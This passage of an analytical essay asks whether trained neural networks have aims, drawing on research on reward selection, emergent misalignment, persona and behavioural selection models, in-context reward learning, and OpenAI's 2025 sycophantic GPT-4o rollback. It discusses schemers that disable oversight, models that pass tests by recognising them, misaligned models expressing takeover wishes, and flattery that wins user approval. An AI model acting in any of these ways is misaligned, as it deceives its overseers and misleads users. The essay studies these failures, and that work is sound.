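Suppose an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time and the ring over a diamond 73% of the time. Each gap in score is then about 1, so the agent should choose the cross over the diamond about 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. They were right in 89.73% of cases.

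The agents' preferences also depended on more than the latest reward. Agents still valued features of their first object after training on a second one that lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Similarly, an animal that has learned that a bell predicts food learns little about a light later presented with the bell. Brown and Young drew on models of this kind of learning and, using a few hidden variables, could predict an agent's preferences quite well from its training history. Reversing the order of the two training stages sometimes changed the result significantly.

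So an agent's direction in a new setting can be stable and differ from the aim of its final training stage, while still following from its training as a whole. The network's design also matters. In two experiments, the reward did not specify whether to go by shape or colour. Brown and Young's agents tended to go by shape more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went by colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

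Coherent preferences are still weak evidence of aims in a richer sense, since a moth may consistently prefer one kind of lamp to another without wanting any of them. The maze results do rule out the idea that an agent outside its training has no stable direction.

### Rewards that select a ready-made policy

Language models start reinforcement learning with a large stock of behaviour from earlier training, so reinforcement learning may select among policies that already exist. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case where they could observe this. They trained a small model with a billion weights on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice questions, each of which began with the label A or B. Half the answers began "I am Alice", followed by the correct answer if the label was A and a refusal if it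 was B. The other half began "I am Bob", followed by a refusal if the label was A and the correct answer if it was B. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The two sets of questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost any knowledge. It came to refuse B questions as it came to answer A questions, although nothing in the reinforcement stage had rewarded refusing. Training on B had the opposite effect.

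Their mathematical model applies the policy-gradient formula from the example of answers A and B to whole policies. A policy's logit changes at the rate *w*(*r* − r̄), where *w* is now the policy's share, *r* its average reward in training, and r̄ the average over all policies. Policies that do worse than the best eventually disappear. For two policies that earn the same top reward, the gap between their logits changes at the rate

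$$\frac{d(\eta_1 - \eta_2)}{dt} = (w_1 - w_2)(r_{\text{top}} - \bar r)$$

so whichever was more common at the start pulls further ahead. Suppose half of a model's answers come from a policy that is helpful everywhere, a fifth from one that is helpful only in training, and the rest from one that is never helpful. The first two earn 1 and the last earns 0, which makes the average 0.7. The helpful policy's logit then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and that of the policy that is helpful only in training rises at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In a replicator step, both would rise by 0.3 and the ratio between them would stay the same. Policy-gradient training therefore favours common policies over rare ones even when the reward is indifferent between them, and what was common depends on earlier training.

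In another experiment, the labels were years. The model began with a mixture of three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2024 policy initially accounted for 78% of answers. After training on questions labelled 2025, the 2025 policy accounted for 81%, and after training on 2026 questions, the 2026 policy accounted for 96%. Each round mostly corrected refusals for the year used in training, while the model still generally refused questions from the following year. Accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout. However, all three policies refused those questions, so training had no policy to select that answered them. If the mixture had also contained a policy that always answered, training might have favoured it.

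These experiments show that a model can keep improving on its training criterion while becoming useless at the same task under a different label. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers themselves put the policies into the model. The labels and names also made the policies unusually easy to tell apart. Barzdukas and colleagues relaxed these simplifications one at a time, for example by using different kinds of question instead of labels, and got the same general pattern, but they found it hard to relax them all at once.

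### The same answer to a different request

The user's request can also affect what a model learns from an answer. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by the AI company Anthropic, discusses this result and a remedy called inoculation prompting. If the prompts in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the model still learns to write it but doesn't become malicious in general.

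Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, whereas a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Both versions of the training favour the same code, but the models behave differently when no code is involved. So the behaviour that training favours doesn't by itself determine what else the model becomes disposed to do.

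The insecure-code experiments trained on example answers rather than with rewards. There is some reason to expect rewards to have the same effect, since the two kinds of update can be identical, as in the example of answers A and B. But practical reward methods also learn from failures, and they use answers the model itself produces, so the claim about rewards needs separate evidence.

A simpler explanation may also account for part of the effect. Next-token training changes a model less when the model already expects the token. If asking for a security flaw raises the probability of the crucial token from 0.02 to 0.9, the training signal from that token, which is one minus its probability, falls from 0.98 to 0.1. Asking for the flaw may therefore protect the model partly because training changes it less. This would explain why the harmful behaviour is weaker when the flaw is requested, but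 not why learning to write bad code produces threats against humanity at all.

### Characters learned from text

Marks and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model. In pretraining, a network has to predict text by and about many kinds of people, real and fictional, so it learns to simulate them. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with this character. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like, because some characters are more likely than others to give that answer to that request.

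In its strictest form, the idea is that training updates probabilities over characters *c* according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid \text{request, answer}) \propto P(c)\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}, c)$$

Suppose a network initially assigns a 1% chance to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to it being honest. A malicious programmer would put a flaw into the code unasked half the time, and an honest one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. One example of an unrequested flaw raises the probability of malice to about 34%. If the user asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class about security, both characters would write it 90% of the time, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is probably too strong, because training also changes models in ways that the version can't describe.

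Other evidence also supports the model. After training on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, a network prompted to respond as Pangolin did so in German, although its training had included no examples of this behaviour. Studies of GPT-4o's internal activity found a pattern that became stronger in versions with emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active when the network processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made the misaligned behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. This is better evidence than the behaviour alone, because it connects the behaviour to a pattern the network used for characters in ordinary text.

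Traces of next-token training also remain outside the usual chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers of a conversation, it treated the sentence as part of a programmer's notebook file and went on to write the file's technical settings. An agent that pursued its own ends in every context would probably not do this. The result suggests that much of what looks like an aim depends on the network being in a conversation that includes the Assistant.

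But a test with an imaginary coin shows that a trained model's preferences can affect even the words it writes for a human speaker. In the text, a human would toss a coin to decide which of two tasks to ask for. Heads meant a harmless calculation about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes to do, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The text stopped just before the result, while the human was still speaking. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and sides of the coin. The trained model generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas the version with pretraining alone gave each side about 50%.

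A pure predictor of text should not favour either outcome of the toss, so later training had evidently changed how the network continues text that isn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles where the preference lies. The network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network may have learned to continue stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

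"The Persona Selection Model" leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour its account explains. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network has no aims of its own, and all the aims belong to the characters it plays. The paper also describes an intermediate case, in which training rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged and the network learns to switch characters whenever the user seems bored. The switching would help hold the user's attention even if none of the characters had that aim. If training produced such a mechanism, it would be misleading to look for the purpose in any of the characters.

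One weakness of the persona selection model is that it is hard to refute. People who can solve advanced mathematics don't normally claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, but some language models have done both. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, just as a novelist who is bad at chemistry may write a chemist who gets chemistry wrong. That may be right, but then many kinds of non-human behaviour can't count as evidence against the persona selection model.

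The amount of reinforcement also matters. Networks that started from random weights and had no human examples have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so reinforcement can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from characters in text. Marks and colleagues expect this possibility to become more important as developers scale up the later stages of training. They hadn't noticed the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when those stages grew substantially, but they hadn't measured its accuracy.

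### Aims that training cannot tell apart

Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025. It is mainly about which patterns in a network reinforcement preserves, whereas the persona selection model is mainly about what the network brings to reinforcement. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their experiments as a simple special case of the behavioural selection model. In this model, a network contains cognitive patterns, which are ways of reasoning or tendencies that drive its actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn rewards, so the patterns most likely to control the network after release are those that did most during training to bring about their own survival.

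At least three very different kinds of pattern can do this equally well.

| Pattern | What it aims at | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High scores, or something closely tied to them | Tries to score well on new tasks, if necessary by methods nobody foresaw |
| Schemer | Some other long-term end, for which it needs influence | Pursues that end when it has the chance, for example by disabling oversight |
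| Bundle of proxies | Many things that paid off in training, such as pleasing the user | Goes on doing those things, but is unlikely to adopt a very unusual strategy |

Suppose a programming model can pass a faulty set of tests by recognising them instead of solving the problem. A reward-seeker, a schemer and a model with a bundle of proxy aims would all do this in training if they were skilled enough. The reward-seeker would do it to get the score, the schemer to survive training, and the third model because passing visible tests is one of its proxies. All three would receive the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over the others. Their behaviour would differ only when the situation changed, and the differences would depend on what is in the weights.

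In a comparison with evolution, Langosco and colleagues note that natural selection favours leaving descendants, but people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Curiosity, a desire for status and a willingness to take risks may all have helped people's ancestors, and these traits now lead different people into research, politics or mountaineering. Knowing only that evolution selected their ancestors for reproduction wouldn't help much in predicting which of them will climb mountains.

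A short calculation indicates when training might favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose a model thinks explicitly about how to score well in a share *p* of its attempts. Those attempts earn *a* on average, and the others earn *b*. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the logit of *p* changes in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(a - b)$$

If *p* is 0.001 and the advantage is 0.3, this is only about 0.0003. Ordinary skill at the task may improve enough to close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking has a better chance if the model often starts that way, or if the habit carries over between tasks. Asking what the grader will check may help with programming, essays and mathematics, while a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with that kind. Training on more varied tasks could therefore make reward-seeking more likely, but it could also make bundles of proxies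 more useful if they carry over just as well. The quantities in the calculation are also hard to measure in real training.

Barzdukas and colleagues mention recent reports of models that reason about whether they are in training and what a likely grader would reward. These reports show that reward-seeking thoughts occur, but such thoughts may not control what a model does in other situations. Their own experiments confirm that rewards can select between existing policies. The experiments don't test whether real training produces reward-seekers, schemers or bundles of proxies, because the researchers made the policies themselves and gave them names that appeared in the answers.

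The two models are compatible. In the formula for policies, the persona selection model concerns the starting shares *w*, and the behavioural selection model concerns the rewards *r*. Both can also explain the insecure code results. If nobody asks for a flaw, the patterns that produce one are mostly careless or malicious, so training strengthens those. If the user asks for it, an obedient pattern also produces it, and much of the strengthening goes to that pattern instead. The models' predictions would differ after very long reinforcement, when the initial shares might matter less and the network might acquire patterns unlike any character in its training text.

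The behavioural selection model leaves out the effects of reflection. A system that reflects on its aims and resolves conflicts among them may end up with aims that training never selected, and this could matter more than selection. The model also leaves out anything like culture. Much of what people want comes from other people rather than from the conditions in which their ancestors evolved. If AI models acquire lasting memories and exchange more information with one another, their aims may likewise keep changing after release. This is unlikely in current models, because they tend to lose coherence over very long contexts and their errors accumulate.

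## Experiments on trial-and-error learning with the weights fixed

Shah and colleagues' agent kept following a bad partner and being penalised for it, even though it could observe its past rewards. Fixed weights don't make this behaviour inevitable. A network's activity still changes with every input, and it can carry a record of what the network has tried and the results. If that record changes what the network does next, the second rung exists in the deployed network as well as in its training.

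### Learning through activity alone

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They trained a recurrent network, which passes activity from each step to the next, to solve bandit problems. On each trial the network chose left or right, and each side gave a reward with its own probability. These probabilities changed with every episode, so always preferring one side did not help.

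Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, had described the method in an earlier paper. An episode lasted 100 trials, and training lasted 20,000 episodes. On every trial the network received its last action, the reward for that action and the number of the trial. Its state *h* and its next action *a* therefore followed

$$h_t = f_w(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_w(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

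(leaving out the trial number). Learning then happens at two speeds:

- During training, reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights *w* to raise the total reward. Since the better side keeps changing, the weights that earn most are those that make the network find it quickly.
- Within an episode, each result changes the state *h*, and the state changes the next choice.
- After training, the researchers freeze the weights and present new problems. The state goes on changing, so the network can still find out which side pays.
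- At the start of each episode the state goes back to its initial value, and the network begins again.

For example, suppose the state contains one estimate for each side, both starting at 0.5, and the weights implement the rule "move the estimate a third of the way towards the result". A losing pull on the left lowers that estimate to 0.33, a winning pull on the right raises the other to 0.67, and the network goes right next time. The rule is in the weights and stays the same, while the two estimates are in the state. (The trained network found a rule of its own, which is harder to read off.)

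With its weights frozen, the network in the 2016 paper lost less reward on new problems than two standard bandit algorithms, but more than the optimal method. This comparison uses the average of the five best of 100 training runs. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance, so it had been learning from the results of its choices. *RL²* (2016) describes the same arrangement, in which the weights store the learning procedure and the network's activity stores the procedure's current state.

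The way a network learns with its weights fixed can differ greatly from the way it was trained. In one test, the payout probabilities shifted quickly in some periods and slowly in others. The frozen network learned faster when they shifted quickly, as people do, and about 37% of its units tracked the speed of change. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the training algorithm's rate of 0.00005.

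Another test had eleven options and five trials. One of the first ten options gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount indicated which option gave 5, so a reward of 0.2 meant the second. A random first choice among the ten gave 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the eleventh, but the network chose the eleventh first and then received 5 on each remaining trial. It could use this clue only because the code had been the same throughout training, and within an episode it only identified which of ten familiar possibilities applied.

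One task in the 2016 paper has the same numbers as the example of the mouse on the ice. Each first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and the place that usually gives a reward changes between episodes. When the frozen network got a reward in a place it had reached by an unlikely slip, it tended to switch to the choice that more often leads there, whereas a simple learner would repeat the choice it had just made. Neuroscientists usually take this pattern as a sign of planning. Wang and colleagues warn that other readings are possible, and the network may just have learned which first choice to make after a reward in each place.

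This network detects the change from its own results, unlike the program that reads a note about the ice. It comes close to meeting Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent, provided that "policy" means the rule the network is currently following.

### Language models that see their scores

Wang and colleagues trained their networks on thousands of problems of one kind so that fast learning would develop. Most language models had no such training, and researchers dispute whether they learn from rewards in a similar way. *TR-ICRL* (2026) calls it a hypothesis that a network with fixed weights carries out reinforcement learning as it processes its context.

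Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Reward Is Enough* with very simple prompts. The model attempts a task and receives a number labelled "Reward". The next prompt repeats the task and adds all the earlier attempts with their rewards. In the main version, the instructions alternate between asking for an attempt completely different from the earlier ones and asking for a higher reward.

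One task was the Game of 24, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, as in 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). Given 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of them at least once when it had a memory of its earlier attempts, and 49% when it did not. Two methods in which the model criticises its attempts in words reached 47% and 44%.

GPT-4.1 generated its own rewards in this game by rating each step on whether 24 still seemed reachable. The method therefore added no outside information, and the model improved by making better use of its own judgement. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory that the model explores through written commands, the environment provided the rewards. The model's best score there averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for attempts without memory and 83 for the better of the two methods based on criticism.

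Song and colleagues also tried setting every reward to zero, and separately gave the model only its last three attempts. Performance fell in both cases. It also fell when they left out the rewards and only asked for answers unlike the earlier ones, so the improvement didn't come only from trying many different answers.

### Recognising the task

Apart from their scores, old attempts show a model what kind of task it faces, what form an answer takes and which approaches are plausible. A model might therefore improve because the attempts help it recognise a familiar task, even if it ignores the scores. In ordinary in-context learning, examples often remain useful when their labels are random.

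Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing only the rewards. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights made repeated attempts at programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks. It received true rewards in some runs and reversed, random or no rewards in others. The model did clearly better in every condition than it did without memory, and its performance curves were nearly the same across conditions. On the programming problems, it did only slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones.

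Kwon and colleagues then gave six models a fixed set of attempts, so that only the rewards could differ. True rewards beat both random and reversed ones in 14 of 360 model-problem combinations. In another 133, the model did better than it had without memory, but true rewards did not beat both alternatives. Ties were probably common, because if rewards had no effect and ties never occurred, true rewards should still have come first in at least a third of the 147 improved cases, or about 49. A tie can't show whether a model would use rewards on a problem that left it more room to improve, so the low count is weaker evidence against learning from rewards than it seems.

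In a more informative measurement, Kwon and colleagues showed the Qwen model ten earlier programs for a problem and counted how often it wrote the worst or the best of them again.

| What the model saw | Repeated the worst | Repeated the best |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this program's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

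The rewards influenced the model in the right direction, since it repeated the best program nearly twice as often with its true reward as with a reversed one. But seeing the worst program made the model much more likely to write it again, and a low score undid only part of this increase. In trial-and-error learning, an action that fails should become less frequent. The order of the programs also mattered more than their rewards, since putting the best one last raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

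Song and colleagues' strongest evidence for learning from rewards comes from a task whose answers the model had probably not seen in training. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had it write the abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording the attempt contained. The best of 1,024 attempts without memory scored 0.44, and the methods based on criticism reached 0.45 and 0.46. With rewards in its context, the model reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The measure doesn't penalise extra words, so the model could have gained partly by writing longer abstracts. A run with the same history but random rewards would better test whether the model learned from the rewards.

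They also looked inside a Qwen model with 32 billion weights while they randomly varied the rewards in its context. Of its 2,048 attention heads, the parts that determine how much the network uses earlier text, 597 responded to the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. So the network registers rewards, as the Kwon experiments also imply, but this doesn't show that it uses them to produce better answers.

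The two groups' results conflict most directly on ScienceWorld, where leaving out rewards hurt performance in one study and made little difference in the other. The groups used different models, and Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten earlier attempts, while Song and colleagues included as many as would fit. Song and colleagues also attached rewards to single steps, which helps show where an attempt went wrong. Neither group tested which of these differences was responsible. Kwon and colleagues add that they didn't try models with more than 100 billion weights.

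### Rewards that contradict training

If a network learns from rewards, new rewards should be able to lead it away from what its training favoured. This happens in small networks, within limits. Song and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks trained on bandit problems also improved on new problems where the opposite options were best. But when Wang and colleagues trained networks on problems where a better reward from one option always meant a worse reward from the other, the networks did worse on problems where the two options' rewards were independent, because their fast learning relied on that relationship.

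Whether rewards can override a language model's existing preferences is an open question. Kwon and colleagues say that their experiments don't settle it, but they expect that rewards alone would seldom prevail. One of their results also suggests this. When they told the model not to imitate repeated failures and to try a different direction, about 30% of its programs still matched one it had seen, the same share as without the instruction.

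A direct test would secretly reward a model for something its training made unlikely, such as choosing the second-best move in a familiar game. If the model came to prefer that move, and went back when the rewards changed, recognition of a familiar task couldn't explain these shifts.

### Failures of exploration

Trial-and-error learning also requires exploration, because a learner that settles too early on what has worked so far may never discover something better. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested whether language models explore enough by describing a bandit problem and all the results so far in a prompt. In most set-ups, the model had a substantial chance of never settling on the best option. When it failed, it had typically stopped choosing that option altogether after some early rounds.

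For example, suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 40%. A learner tries each once, and A fails while B succeeds, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the learner then always picks the option with the better record, it will never try A again, because A's average stays at zero while B's falls towards 0.4.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports more mixed findings. Language models used past results well in small problems but less well in moderately large ones. Models trained to reason before answering did better than others, and short summaries of the results helped. When the range of possible actions was huge, models were good at proposing a few worth trying. That skill relies on prior knowledge, so it is closer to the third rung.

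The replay experiment shows another weakness. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a failure can make other answers more likely, but a failure stored in the context also serves as an example, and language models tend to imitate the examples in their context. Storing failures may therefore lead a model to produce similar answers.

### Maps and plans inside an agent

A network that learned by trial and error would need some internal direction that the results of its trials could correct. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model moved one square at a time through a grid towards a goal. It could see the whole grid, so it had nothing to explore. Arghal and colleagues used fully visible grids because language models, including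 the most advanced ones they tried, did badly in partly hidden grids and often retraced their steps.

The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the positions of the goal and walls rather than to familiar layouts.

The model was less steady when a grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and always reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to connect keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent also tended to go for keys, because of its own rewards. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment,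 the prompt set the goal, and an older association from training competed with it.

The researchers trained small networks called probes to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. The probes were right about 70% of the time. They usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were poor at finding walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the grid decoded by the probes. This is consistent with the model aiming at the goal using an imprecise internal map. But the real grid still accounted for the model's moves better than the decoded grid did, so the probes hadn't fully captured whatever was guiding the model.

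Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. For longer sequences, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, and the probe got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because paths often run straight. If a path continued in the same direction 70% of the time, guessing the same direction for all five moves would succeed about 6% of the time.

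Arghal and colleagues tested whether the information the probes found controls the model's choices. They replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Its choices changed only if they did this in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The experiment gives some evidence that the model represents a goal and upcoming moves, but little evidence yet that these representations produce its behaviour. It also doesn't test learning, because the model never had to change course after a bad result.

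### How the learning could last

Wang and colleagues' network lost everything it had learned during an episode when the episode ended. A language model whose weights stay fixed during use similarly loses what it learned in a conversation, unless something carries the text over. This is usually done with a memory file, where the surrounding software saves notes that it later puts back into the context.

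The contents of the file affect the results. When Kwon and colleagues replaced earlier programs with written reflections on what had gone wrong, the model repeated old programs only about 12% of the time, compared with 16% with no memory. Reflections may therefore convey a failure without leading the model to copy it. But less repetition does not necessarily mean better performance, and in Song and colleagues' Game of 24, attempts with scores led to far more solutions than reflections did.

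The software that maintains a memory file can also do the selecting without the model's help. If it saves only the highest-scoring attempts, and the model ignores the scores and imitates whatever is in the file, the model's answers may still improve because the software has discarded the failures. The model and the software together would then learn by trial and error, although the model contributed only the attempts and the imitation. Reinforcement fine-tuning divides the work in much the same way between the network and the program that updates it.

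As with the rat's reward centre on the shelf, it matters less that the file is outside the network as long as the software keeps supplying the notes. But the notes are easier to separate from the learner. Someone can delete them, edit them or give them to another model, which may then benefit from attempts it never made.

It also doesn't matter much that these networks don't set their own standard of success, since animals don't choose their reinforcers either. Training made Wang and colleagues' network treat one of its inputs as something to increase. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the prompt labelled a number as a reward and often included an instruction to get more of it. However, a standard from a prompt is less stable than hunger, because the next user can replace it with the opposite.

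To count as the network's own trial and error, the learning should meet four conditions:

- The network tries different actions, including some that don't look best at first.
- Reversing the results, with the actions unchanged, changes what it goes on to do.
- The change lasts until the same choice comes up again, without other software deciding which results to keep.
- It can learn something that its training hadn't already made likely.

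Wang and colleagues' network meets the first three within an episode, and it meets the fourth as long as the new problem resembles those it trained on. That makes it a trial-and-error learner in Godfrey-Smith's sense, even though it loses what it learned when the episode ends, just as a rat that lost its memory every night would still learn by trial and error during the day.

The language models in these experiments only partly meet the conditions. They often explore badly, and rewards usually change their choices less than just seeing an earlier attempt does. The results on unseen abstracts are the best evidence that a model can learn something new from scores alone, but they still need a control with false rewards. Much of what looks like trial and error in a conversation may be imitation.

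## Observations of developers' revisions and of systems in use

A language model's lasting faults usually disappear only when developers revise it, whatever it can learn within a conversation. Companies rarely describe how they make these revisions, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) does so in detail, because the company had to explain why an update to ChatGPT had gone wrong.

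### How a company revises a model

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, developers often test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them in one model. They fine-tune a pretrained base model using example answers from people or existing models and several reward signals. These signals score, for example, whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

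Updates therefore differ mostly in their recipe, meaning the example answers, the reward signals and how much each signal counts. Developers presumably carry most of the recipe over to the next update, so the recipe has descendants, but a fine-tuned network normally has none if every update starts again from a base model, as this description suggests. In the terms Grzankowski and colleagues borrowed from biology, the recipe is the replicator and the network is the interactor, whose dealings with users affect which parts of the recipe survive. An old network can still influence a new one directly if it wrote some of the new one's example answers.

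A candidate model has to pass several tests before release. Fixed sets of questions measure its mathematics, programming and conversation. Safety tests, which can stop a release, mostly cover harm that a malicious user could do with the model. Experienced staff also talk to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the model. Sales indirectly influence this last test, because people who dislike a product tend to use it less.

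Developers choose each change because they expect it to help, but they are much less able to predict how the changes will work together. Ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to train, and a change that helps by itself may do harm when combined with others.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing one such update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days later, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

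The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first, simpler account, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

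A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *v* of the total reward, the two answers earn

$$R_{\text{frank}} = 0.8 - 0.5v, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5 + 0.4v$$

The flattering answer wins once *v* is above one third. Suppose two changes each add 0.2 to this share. With either change alone, the frank answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more common.

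None of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI's staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update.

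The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model on something other than those ratings.

OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing any weights. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

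Natural selection has no equivalent of this rollback, because it can't bring back an extinct variety from a stored copy. The rollback replaced all the weights, so it presumably removed the benefits of the more recent data along with the flattery.

The company then said it would add tests for flattery, treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. So the episode affected the standard for later versions as well as the version involved. Unlike a species, which can't decide to face a different test, developers can revise a standard because they understand why it failed.

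### Whose purpose the flattery served

OpenAI's developers did not want the flattery. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, and the developers removed it as soon as they recognised it. They chose the new reward signal because they wanted to please users. That explains why they made the update, but flattery was not their purpose in the way that thick fleece is the purpose of a farmer who breeds sheep for it.

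The users are not much better candidates. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a poem wants to hear that the poem is good, or is perhaps just being polite, but isn't asking for a model that encourages impulsive decisions. The effect came from adding up many users' ratings, and no single user could see the total.

On the selected-effects theory, the flattery still has the function of winning approval. The case therefore supports the earlier objection to the idea that human feedback gives a model the function of telling the truth. Feedback can reward both truth and flattery, and small changes in the weighting may decide which dominates.

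The causal definition of an agent gives a similar result for the training stage. If users had reliably rated flattery poorly, the same reward signal would have made it rarer. The network and the program that updated it were thus directed at approval, whatever the developers intended. After release, the developers corrected the model by a different standard, so one part of the pipeline removed the flattery that another had encouraged. The pipeline as a whole again had no single purpose.

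It is less clear whether the network itself was trying to please people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate it. That wording suggests an aim, but a habit could have looked the same, as it could with the CoinRun agent. Users who dislike praise would provide a better test, because a network that aimed at approval would become blunt with them, while one with only a habit of praise would keep praising them.

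The episode also lacks a control group. To find out what the ratings did, researchers would have to train two versions of the model that differed only in their use of the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It is also reporting on itself and has an interest in presenting the fault as an understandable mistake. Its admission that it overruled its own testers is more credible than the rest of its account because it makes the company look bad.

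### Models retrained from live use

GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed while people used it. Some models in Cursor, a program for writing software, keep the same weights for only a few hours at a time. One of them, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses the accepted and rejected suggestions to train the model further (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

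In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

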